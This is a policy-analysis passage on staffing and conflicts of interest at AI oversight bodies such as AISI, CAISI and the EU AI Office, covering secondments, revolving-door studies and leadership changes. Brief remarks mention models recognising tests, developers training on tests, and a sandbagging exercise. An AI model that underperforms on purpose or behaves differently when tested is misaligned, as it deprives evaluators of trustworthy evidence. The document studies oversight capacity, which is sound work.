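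A biased expert may still be better than an impartial novice, however. In the earlier invented example, the expert wrongly accepted 20 per cent of poor work and the novice 50 per cent. If shares in a developer made the expert more lenient towards it, the share of its poor work that the expert accepted would have to reach 70 per cent before the developer had as little reason to do good work as it had with the novice. But at 50 per cent, the expert would already be accepting as much of that developer's poor work as the novice. A novice's mistakes also do not systematically favour one company.

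David Sacks's time in the White House is a test of the flexible approach. Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026 as a special government employee, a part-time category limited to 130 days in any 365, or an average of two and a half days a week. The appointment did not require him to sell or publicly disclose his assets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar*. He could remain a paid partner at his firm, Craft Ventures, because Section 209 does not apply to such employees, but he needed waivers because Section 208 does.

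Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). As a special government employee, he did not qualify for the tax deferral. The stakes he kept included two in private crypto companies, BitGo and Lightning Labs, which Fortune (2025) put at about 2.5 and 1.1 per cent of his total assets.

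*David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) reported that a waiver in March 2025 let Sacks work on crypto policy anyway, and that a second in June covered his AI holdings. That December, he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, told the broadcaster that these were "sham ethics waivers" meant to let Sacks profit from his position. Sacks replied that selling had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Warren's letter casts some doubt on that approval, because the March waiver, as she quoted it, records that the White House consulted the ethics office but leaves the decision to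 the White House's discretion.

The reasoning in that waiver would be of little use to a typical AI researcher. The waiver treated Sacks's remaining crypto interests as insubstantial because they made up less than 3.8 per cent of his investments, and Loizos noted that it gave no dollar amounts. For someone with $1 billion invested, 3.8 per cent is $38 million. The researcher in the worked example has $4.4 million in Anthropic shares and might have $400,000 in other savings, so the shares would be about 92 per cent of the total. Using percentages makes some sense, since a person with everything in one company has more to fear from a bad result. But it also makes a waiver easier to get for a very rich investor than for the specialists CAISI needs.

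The March waiver was also limited to matters "of general applicability" to the crypto industry, according to a passage quoted by The Lever. A similar waiver might let a researcher with Anthropic shares help write standards for all developers, but it would not let them review Anthropic's latest model, the task that most needs their expertise.

Part-time service was hard for outsiders to verify. In a September 2025 letter released by Senator Warren's office (2025), Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked. The administration was on its 167th business day, and no public record showed whether he had stayed within the 130-day limit. Craft had said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay within it. Sacks left in March 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had ended. Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks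 Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that he had not served the days consecutively.

Sacks moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology as co-chair. Reuters described the council as a federal advisory committee, and part-time members of such committees can get a waiver under the looser test. In June he praised a change that shortened the government's voluntary review of new AI models from 90 days to 30. He called it a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). Many people with no AI investments would agree with him. Nothing in the public record shows that his holdings shaped his view, but because of the waivers, outsiders cannot rule it out.

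That uncertainty may be tolerable in an adviser whose arguments others can read and contest, but it is harder to accept in a reviewer whose evidence is confidential. For reviewers, selling the shares and deferring the tax is the better remedy. Developers could speed up the sale by exempting staff who leave for a public body from lock-ups, or by buying back their private shares at a price set by an outside valuer.

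## Secondments and moves between government and AI companies

A researcher who resigns from a developer to join a public body loses unvested shares and usually takes a large pay cut. A secondment, which is a temporary posting to another organisation, can avoid both losses because the researcher keeps their old job and often their old salary. But a developer's employee would then be judging the developer's own models or those of its rivals. American and EU rules largely prevent this by limiting secondments to staff of governments, universities and nonprofits, which also excludes most people with recent experience of training a frontier model.

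### American secondments

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the federal personnel agency's guide to the scheme, explains that the borrowing agency and the home employer negotiate the cost, and the agency may pay all, some or none of it. A posting can last two years and be extended by up to two more. Organisations other than governments and universities must prove they are nonprofits when they apply to take part, so Anthropic or Google could not send anyone.

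The scheme could let CAISI get around its $197,200 salary ceiling. Secondees who take on a set of tasks rather than an established federal post keep their salary from their home employer. A computer science professor on $300,000 could spend two years testing models for CAISI without a pay cut. The university might have to bear some of the cost. Salary limits can affect how much agencies reimburse, according to GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog.

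The professor would report to CAISI's managers and be subject to the same criminal conflict-of-interest laws as permanent staff. They could lead a project but not rate, reward or discipline federal employees. Federal law would forbid them to disclose confidential information, but they would leave with what they had learned about testing models. OPM intends secondees to use their new skills afterwards, and requires each written agreement to explain how. It also tells agencies not to offer secondees permanent jobs, so CAISI would have to replace the professor after four years at most.

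Agencies make little use of the scheme. GAO examined four that seemed likely to use it often and found that secondees made up less than 1 per cent of their civilian workforce in any year from 2016 to 2020. That could still be many people in a large department, and CAISI would need only a handful. OPM had no reliable count of the scheme's use across government.

### National experts in Brussels

The European Commission takes staff on loan as seconded national experts. Under the *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment*, the expert's employer continues to pay the salary and the Commission usually adds a living allowance. The first posting lasts six months to two years, and renewals can bring the total to four years, or six in exceptional cases. The employer is normally a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation. The Commission can accept someone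 from an independent, non-profit university or research body case by case, but anyone from a company would need special permission from the commissioner in charge of personnel.

National experts seconded to the Commission may take instructions only from it, even though another employer pays them. They assist officials, but cannot hold management posts or make commitments on the Commission's behalf. They remain bound by a duty of discretion after they leave, but they return home knowing how the Commission runs an investigation. This is partly a benefit for the EU, because national authorities enforce other parts of the AI Act.

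In May 2024 the European Commission (2024) wrote to member states asking for 20 national experts to join the new AI Office. Seven posts were for lawyers, seven for policy specialists and six for technology specialists. Those six had to come mainly from national civil services, where people who have trained or audited a frontier model must be very rare, so the scheme is probably a better source of lawyers than of alignment researchers.

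### Secondees in the British government

Britain is less strict about where secondees come from. Civil Service Careers' *Civil Service Secondments* defines an inward secondee as someone who works for a department but remains an employee of an outside organisation, and some of these organisations are companies. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for technical staff, in which a written agreement sets the terms, and the secondee agrees objectives with the department and keeps in regular contact with the home employer. That contact is harmless for someone who designs government websites, but awkward for someone reviewing a safety report written by their home employer or one of its competitors.

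The AI Security Institute (AISI) has used secondments since its early days. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised posts of 12 to 24 months, on loan or secondment, at £85,000 to £135,000. Its 2026 call for specialists in controlling AI agents, *Expression of Interest*, still mentions secondment as a way to join and notes that secondees' benefits may differ.

AISI might set rules for secondees like those published by UKRI, another British public body. UKRI's *Managing conflicts of interest of EPSRC-seconded staff* requires secondees to a research funder to declare their interests every year and forbids them to use the funder's confidential information in their other role. A similar ban would give limited protection at AISI, where staff see several developers' models before release. A secondee from one developer could keep a rival's test results secret and still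 remember which methods had worked.

Staff placements by outside employers have caused controversy in the science department, which housed AISI until July 2026. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and Faculty, a British technology firm, had all placed staff there. The Tony Blair Institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded them straight back to their old job. openDemocracy called this a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying old colleagues. However, none of the three organisations is a frontier developer, and the civil servant led the government's AI programme, not AISI's tests.

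### Privately funded fellowships

Foundations and companies also sponsor fellowships that place specialists in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, pays fellows with technical backgrounds while they work in federal agencies or Congress for up to two years. The host office directs their work.

In 2025, Meta, Britain's science department and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre, set up a pilot to bring AI specialists into government. C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) lists better government use of open-source technology among its aims. Meta had released many of its models for free download, so it stood to gain from officials who knew how to build with such models. Meta should not sponsor the person who reviews its safety report, but this interest is no reason to distrust a fellow who builds a planning tool.

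| Scheme | Who pays | Who directs the work | Length | What the person takes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US secondment | The agency, the home employer or both | The agency | Up to two years, plus two | Testing skills, but no right to disclose confidential information |
| EU national expert | The home employer, with an allowance from the Commission | The Commission | Six months to four years, exceptionally six | Knowledge of how the Commission works, under a duty of discretion |
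| AISI secondee | Depends on the written agreement | AISI | 12 to 24 months in the 2024 advert | Possibly, knowledge of several developers' unreleased models |
| Private fellowship | Usually the sponsor | The host office | Often one or two years | Contacts, and knowledge of how officials make decisions |

### The dispute over Benjamin Buchanan's posting

Even when a secondee comes from a university, critics may object to the university's funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) described one such case. Jason Matheny, a White House adviser from March 2021 to June 2022, had used the 1970 Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Matheny was the founding director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan, and the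 federal government reimbursed the university every month.

CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. At the White House, Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep the restrictions. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, complained that there were reasonable grounds for concern that AI fellows recruited under the Act were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders".

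Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and pointed out that Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts. The Examiner asked for Matheny's comment through the RAND Corporation, which he now runs, but printed none.

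The documents show who paid Buchanan, but the Examiner itself accepts that they do not show that a donor influenced his work. Anthropic's letter came at least two and a half years after he joined the White House, and many people with no stake in the company wanted the same export controls.

Still, the case points to a gap in the law. Section 208 covers the financial interests of the secondee and the home employer, here Georgetown, but not the investments of the employer's donors. An agency could ask secondees to name their employer's largest donors and keep them away from models in which those donors have a large stake. This would be a sensible precaution for reviewers because their findings can directly affect one company's value.

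### How the prospect of a company job might affect a reviewer

A secondee's return employer is known in advance, while a permanent official might leave for any of several developers. Researchers disagree about how that prospect affects the official's work. Officials may be lenient with companies they hope to join, or they may be tougher because a rigorous investigation demonstrates skills that a company would pay for.

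James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, described another way regulators may become lenient, even without the prospect of an industry job. They may come to see problems as the industry does because they identify with its people, respect them and mix with them. Such an official may sincerely believe that a company's evidence is good enough. Banning officials from later industry jobs or having them sell their shares would not address this.

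### What studies of other regulators found

The best-known evidence that officials work harder comes from the SEC. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers involved in 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. It compared lawyers who later joined private law firms with other lawyers on measures such as the damages collected and whether the SEC had named the chief executive as a defendant. On average, enforcement was tougher when the lawyers later left for private practice, but some groups, including lawyers based in Washington, showed signs of leniency.

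However, law firms may hire the best SEC lawyers, who would have won tougher penalties anyway. In that case, the study would provide little evidence about whether the hope of a job made anyone try harder.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used their collection of bank regulators' CVs to test whether banks reward leniency with jobs. They found that more regulators left for banks when enforcement in their state was intense, and even more people became regulators at those times. If banks were rewarding leniency, one would expect more regulators to leave when enforcement was slack. The findings fit the idea that banks want people who understand complicated rules. But the study compares flows of staff across states, not individual decisions, so it could miss a minority of examiners who did favours for a future employer.

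In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster studied financial firms that hired former regulators. Measures of a firm's risk tended to fall after the hire, which is easier to explain if the firm wanted knowledge of risk management than if it wanted influence. Share prices also tended to rise on news of such hires, but investors could have welcomed either the knowledge or the influence.

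The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied patent examiners, some of whom later joined the law firms that file applications for inventors. They used records of individual decisions to compare how the same examiner treated a future employer and other firms. Examiners granted 10 to 20% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient toward other firms they might have wanted to join. The patents they granted because of this leniency were of lower quality, judged by how often later patents cited them.

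Career incentives are a more likely cause of the examiners' leniency than a shared outlook. An examiner who thinks like the lawyers at one firm might approve more of its applications and later fit in well there, but that would not explain why the leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring.

### Which findings apply to AI

Reviewing a safety report is more like examining a patent than arguing a court case, because the reviewer makes a technical judgement, based on confidential material, that few outsiders can check. There are also far fewer developers than patent law firms, so almost every report a reviewer reads comes from a possible employer. Favouritism is therefore hard to detect, because there are few reports from other companies to compare. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare thousands of patent decisions, whereas an AISI researcher might work on a few models a year from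 three or four companies.

Even so, leniency on the scale found at the patent office would do less damage than a lack of expertise. In the earlier invented example, an expert who accepted a fifth more of the poor work would let through 24 per cent of it instead of 20. The developer's gain from doing good work would fall only from 30 to 26, whereas with the novice the developer did better by doing poor work. This comparison assumes that leniency affects all poor work equally, but it would probably be worse in close cases involving a valuable model, where the reviewer's judgement matters most.

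The SEC result is more relevant to staff who attack models' safeguards. Finding a new way past those safeguards demonstrates a skill that developers want, while failing to break a model does not. AISI publishes some of this research, so other companies can see who did it. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by autumn 2026, which makes good work there harder for outside employers to notice.

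None of the four studies tests Kwak's explanation well, because they mostly compare officials who leave with officials who stay, and both groups may share the industry's outlook. Research on the EU's national experts provides some indirect evidence. Suvarierol and van den Berg write in *Bridge builders or bridgeheads in Brussels* that these experts have a dual loyalty because they serve the Commission but expect to return to a national government. *Tensions of governance in the European Commission*, which draws on surveys and interviews with current and former experts, found that national interests had much less effect on their decisions than their department, their professional expertise and the interests of the EU as a whole. If that holds for AI, a secondee's profession may matter more than who pays them. But people may underestimate an employer's influence when they describe their own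 behaviour.

Much of the alignment research profession works in the AI industry. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from AISI and elsewhere, argues that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. A reviewer trained at one of those companies might accept good test results without asking whether there is any theoretical reason to expect the same behaviour outside the tests. But Resolution's chief founder, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at three AI companies, so people who have worked in the industry do not necessarily adopt its views.

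### Where AI officials come from and go

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (October 2026) studied 27 former chief AI officers, the officials who oversee an agency's own use of AI. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. Travis Hoppe fits this pattern. He spent 15 years in federal service, became the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and then took the same title at a company called GroundVue, according to GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*.

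The Brookings finding makes it less likely that people take these posts mainly as a way into a new industry. They might still do favours for their old field, because those who expect to return to it have reason to stay on good terms with it. The federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, went back to his old company, the data firm Palantir, as *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026) reported in July. Neither he nor the chief AI officers were responsible for judging frontier developers' safety claims, and 27 people are too few to say much about those who are.

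The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, published a much larger count in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which had found 98 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry by 3 August. The group's definition of the industry includes consultancies, lobby groups and venture capital firms as well as companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The count has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI companies hired more of these officials than other industries did. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), written for the same group, Dardari argues that such hiring helps the industry obtain lax regulation and lucrative contracts. Testing that claim would require comparing these officials' decisions in office with those of colleagues who went elsewhere.

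The evidence on moves between AI companies and AISI, CAISI and the AI Office consists of individual careers. Irving, Jade Leung, Simon Möller and Collin Burns had worked at developers before a public body recruited them. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

Other moves did not involve a developer. Transformer identified Jan Brauner, from the University of Oxford and RAND, as the first member of the AI Office's safety unit. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). These examples don't show how common each kind of move is, because the press rarely reports a junior researcher leaving AISI for a developer.

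Peter Wallich, a senior adviser at AISI, left for the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he said that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff in the British government. He also thought that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels, though well meant, can make it harder to identify people with unusual technical skills. More than 400 civil servants had taken a frontier AI course that he developed with a colleague, so some of his knowledge remained in government.

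### Geoffrey Irving's move to Resolution

Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist. He did important early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He also led the teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. This experience makes him unusually well qualified to judge a developer's alignment work.

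In June 2026 Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, and six co-founders launched Resolution, a nonprofit initially called Sequent that planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Two of the co-founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI's alignment team, and more researchers from that team also joined. The other four co-founders came from Timaeus, a research group that studies how models learn.

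Resolution could afford to grow quickly. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported in July that Resolution had secured $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The base grant alone would pay one researcher AISI's top salary for about 550 years, although Resolution will spend a lot of it on computing power. Resolution promises pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, but cannot match the equity that developers offer.

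The funding also came quickly. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation with Coefficient Giving, which is less time than applicants wait for a job at the AI Office.

More such offers are likely. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher salaries "to compete for top talent". It is also looking for people to found new organisations, especially staff at frontier AI companies, whom AISI and CAISI would also like to recruit.

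Well-funded nonprofits appeal to researchers who would accept lower pay to do public work, because they can offer a similar sense of purpose and more money than government, without civil service promotion rules. AISI may therefore lose a larger share of its most committed staff to nonprofits than to developers, even though developers pay more.

In their launch statement, the founders argue that alignment needs a large organisation devoted to theory, and that none existed. They say they did not join a developer because they wanted to be free to raise the alarm if alignment proved too difficult, and to avoid pressure to work on the same problems as everyone else. The statement gives no sign that Irving left AISI for money.

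AISI may still benefit from their work, because Resolution plans to publish most of its research. Better theory could help every reviewer decide how far to trust a test result. But AISI can no longer ask Irving to read a confidential safety report unless it hires him as an outside adviser. Resolution also admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting people whom other alignment groups need. It does not plan to train beginners who need a lot of supervision, so at first it will add few new researchers to the field.

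American law could let the government borrow some of these people back. As a nonprofit, Resolution could ask an agency to certify it as eligible under the 1970 Act and then second a researcher to CAISI on their existing salary, provided the researcher was a US citizen. Cruz's objection to the White House fellows would apply more strongly to such a posting. Resolution depends on Moskovitz's philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity. CAISI would have to decide whether a Resolution employee should review Anthropic's models.

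## Staffing of the UK AI Security Institute

AISI lost other leaders besides Irving in 2026. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to GCHQ in August, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, gave up her full-time post at the end of September. AISI still had more than 100 technical staff, and in October the Treasury promised it another £120 million. It is less clear how many of those staff can judge a developer's alignment work, or who decides when they disagree.

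### Growth since 2023

Most of AISI's growth came after 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes an increase from "dozens to hundreds of staff" in about two years. The foundation had just hired AISI's strategy principal, Brigit Goebelbecker, so it had a well-informed source. But "hundreds" is imprecise and includes policy and operations staff.

In its annual report for the year to March 2026, the science department said AISI had more than 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026). Irving and several alignment researchers then left for Resolution, but on 12 October Narayan still spoke of "over a hundred" technical experts. Because both figures are minimums, they could both be true even if the number of staff had changed a lot, for example from 140 in March to 110 in October.

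Only some of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) staff work on alignment. AISI lists seven examples of its research areas, including alignment, control, cyber misuse, human influence and how well society copes with AI. If 100 people were spread evenly across the seven, about 14 would work on alignment. The real split may be quite different, but if the alignment team is small, losing a few of its senior researchers could matter a great deal to AISI while hardly changing its total headcount.

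Job listings give a rough idea of the AI Security Institute's structure. In October, the institute grouped some of its research teams under "Risks" and others under "Solutions". "Risks" included a team for cyber and autonomous systems and one for chemistry and biology. "Solutions" included the alignment team and the red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses. The institute also had a human influence team and a core technology team.

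AISI's website listed its funding as £66 million a year in June 2026. DSIT's research budget for the four years from April 2026 includes £240 million for AISI, an average of £60 million a year. The two figures may not cover the same things, but they suggest that AISI's funding was flat or falling slightly before the autumn.

*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) announced the extra £120 million on 24 October. The money is for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards. If the Treasury spreads it over the same four years, AISI's average funding will rise from £60 million to £90 million a year. The announcement does not divide the money between staff and other costs.

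### How AISI attracted its staff

AISI had close ties to the prime minister's office from the start. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, had been deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister, according to the government biography *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Henry de Zoete, who led the effort to set up AISI, was then the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung took on that role in August 2025 while remaining AISI's chief technology officer. A researcher joining AISI could therefore expect important findings to reach senior ministers quickly, which few government scientists can expect.

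AISI also put people from AI companies and universities in charge of its research. Besides Irving, they included Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, who had a background at DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Good researchers often choose a job for the colleagues, so a few well-known recruits can make it easier to hire others. In *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), the then director described a team with direct experience of frontier AI, "drawn from around the world".

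The work also attracted staff. AISI describes itself as "like a startup in the government", and its staff do their own research as well as testing. They see models before release and learn how developers build them. They have priority on a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, and AISI can award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. AISI offered recruits several attractions at once, so its growth can't show which mattered most.

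### The leadership changes of 2025 and 2026

Ilott left the director's post in 2025 to become the science department's interim director general for AI, a role that included responsibility for AISI. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Beaumont would replace him. Beaumont stayed for less than a year.

De Zoete returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. According to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026), he began his career in Conservative politics and ran the digital side of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the EU. He also founded a company that helped people with their household bills. In August, UKTN reported his appointment as AISI's director, with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer.

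Burnikell had been head of safety at the 2023 taskforce and later deputy director of AISI's research unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams, according to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*. By 30 November, AISI was calling both men its directors on the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Either Burnikell received a new title during the autumn or AISI was using the term informally for him.

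Leung changed roles on 23 September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gave personal circumstances as her reason for stepping back from her two full-time roles. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government promised to appoint a new AI adviser to the prime minister, but did not mention a new chief technology officer.

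| Post | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Henry de Zoete from August; Nate Burnikell also described as a director by 30 November |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | Leung left at the end of September; no successor named in the announcement |
| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving, who launched Resolution that month | No successor named in the August or September announcements |
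| Research director | Chris Summerfield | AISI inviting expressions of interest on 12 October |

AISI's website still listed Irving as chief scientist in June, the month he launched Resolution, so the exact date he left is unclear. The research director position is even less clear. In October, AISI may have been replacing Summerfield, preparing for him to leave, or adding a second director.

Of the new leaders, De Zoete knows how to get money and attention from Downing Street, and Burnikell has been with the organisation through every stage since 2023, but neither strength makes up for the loss of Irving's technical experience. Specialists may disagree about whether a low misbehaviour rate reflects a real improvement or means that the developer trained the model on the test, and someone senior then has to decide who is right. AISI could have asked its chief scientist in 2024, but it was less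 clear whom it would ask in autumn 2026.

### Is AISI short of money or people?

AISI's budget could pay for many more researchers. If 100 technical staff all earned its top salary of £145,000, their salaries and pension contributions would cost about £16.7 million a year, a quarter of the £66 million AISI had available. Employer taxes, computing and other staff would add a lot to that, but most technical staff earn less than the top salary. This suggests that the size of the budget did not stop AISI from hiring another 20 alignment researchers. More money might still have helped if AISI could have used it to pay each researcher more.

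The job board does not show a hiring crisis, however. On 12 October it had eight listings, four of which only invited expressions of interest, without a definite post to fill. An organisation that had money for dozens of people but could not find them would normally advertise more jobs. AISI may have been waiting for the Treasury to confirm its new funding, which it did 12 days later. It may also have been filling posts from its lists of interested candidates.

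Two of the four definite openings were in alignment, one to lead work on the risks of AI agents and one to attack models as part of an "alignment red team". Counting the search for a research director, three listings were for people who might have to judge alignment evidence. One would expect such vacancies after researchers left for Resolution, though AISI might have created these posts anyway.

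Turnover figures would help to settle the matter, because steady hiring can hide heavy losses. Too few departures are known to calculate a turnover rate. Several of those who left, including Irving, Goebelbecker and Peter Wallich, went to nonprofits rather than to developers offering equity, so matching company salaries would probably not have kept them all.

AISI may therefore have more trouble finding people than money, but only for senior posts that require rare skills. The pool of candidates is much larger for a software engineer on the chemistry and biology team, another of the October vacancies.

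### What the staff produce

AISI evaluated more than 30 leading models between November 2023 and December 2025, a little over one a month, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI's report combined the results to show general trends, so readers could not use it to check a developer's safety claims about a model against AISI's findings on that model.

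AISI's tests before release have exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The developers had either missed them or not yet fixed them, so the number is good evidence that AISI's staff add something to the companies' own checks. It is weaker evidence that the models became safer, because the count includes minor flaws as well as serious ones, and developers decide what to fix before release.

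Another evaluation compared how well open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, carry out cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute reports on its home page that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

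A company can refuse dangerous requests to its closed model and suspend users who make them, but someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. If open models catch up within four to seven months, good safeguards on a closed model delay wide access to the same hacking ability by roughly that long. The safeguards can still be worth having, since defenders can use the time to fix their systems.

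AISI can do this sort of work without a developer's permission, because the open models are public and the older closed ones are already on sale. Its large study of how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*, is further evidence that its research is good. But cyber tasks and persuasion experiments produce fairly clear scores, and the evidence that AISI's staff can judge alignment is weaker. Even before Irving left, its specialists did poorly in the sandbagging game despite having wide access.

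### The November letter and AISI's workload

On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter, and the next day he read MPs two passages from it on the pace of AI development. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), AISI told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

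The warning has consequences for AISI's own staff and budget, though neither passage mentions them. If developers release stronger models more often and AISI's headcount stays the same, each reviewer has less time per model, and the work gets harder as models become better at recognising tests. AISI could automate some of the testing, but people would still have to interpret the results.

The letter also shows that AISI kept its direct access to the prime minister through the changes in leadership. Burnham received AISI's assessment on a Sunday and changed his public position the next day. He called the institute a "global asset" and credited Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded it.

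He then proposed four principles for international talks, including independent verification of how developers manage risk, which might even involve experts working inside the companies. Burnham did not say these experts would come from AISI. If they did, placing three at each of four developers would take 12 people, almost the whole 14-person alignment team in the earlier example.

AISI was already taking on more work. Narayan announced in October that it would have a significant role in technical standards. Burnham wants Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement on AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. They advise AISI not to become a research funder or lead the use of AI in public services.

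Their own proposals would also need staff. They want AISI to support British companies that test AI, and to do more research on verification and on tracing what AI agents have done. They argue that less testing before release would free up time for this. That may be right, but early access to new models is one of the reasons researchers join, so AISI might end up with fewer staff if it gave up much of this testing.

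### Dependence on developers and Washington

The main criticism of AISI is that it has no legal power over developers, and in September 2026 this had practical consequences. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was US policy for every new frontier model. Claude Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI.

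Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI could have tested the public versions in the meantime, but by then anyone could have been exploiting a weakness it found. Repeated gaps might make researchers resign, even though one of 17 days would not, because the job would lose much of what distinguishes it from one at a university.

Chi Onwurah had already asked Narayan, in the letter the House of Commons published, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Supporters of the voluntary system can reply that it has produced access agreements with the major developers, more than 30 evaluations and much useful research without any legislation. They can also point out that a British law might not have helped in September. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so a British legal duty would have left them to choose between the British government and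 the American one, which can do them far more harm.

This reply is convincing about the September dispute but less so about ordinary disagreements. If a developer withheld its training records for commercial reasons, with no pressure from Washington, a legal power to demand them would help AISI's staff, who can currently only ask.

MPs have had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to de Zoete in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). The committee had asked in July for a meeting to gather evidence for an inquiry into AI and work, and heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI then offered a date in the autumn party conference recess, when the MPs would be away. Byrne wrote that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way, and asked for a reply by 15 September.

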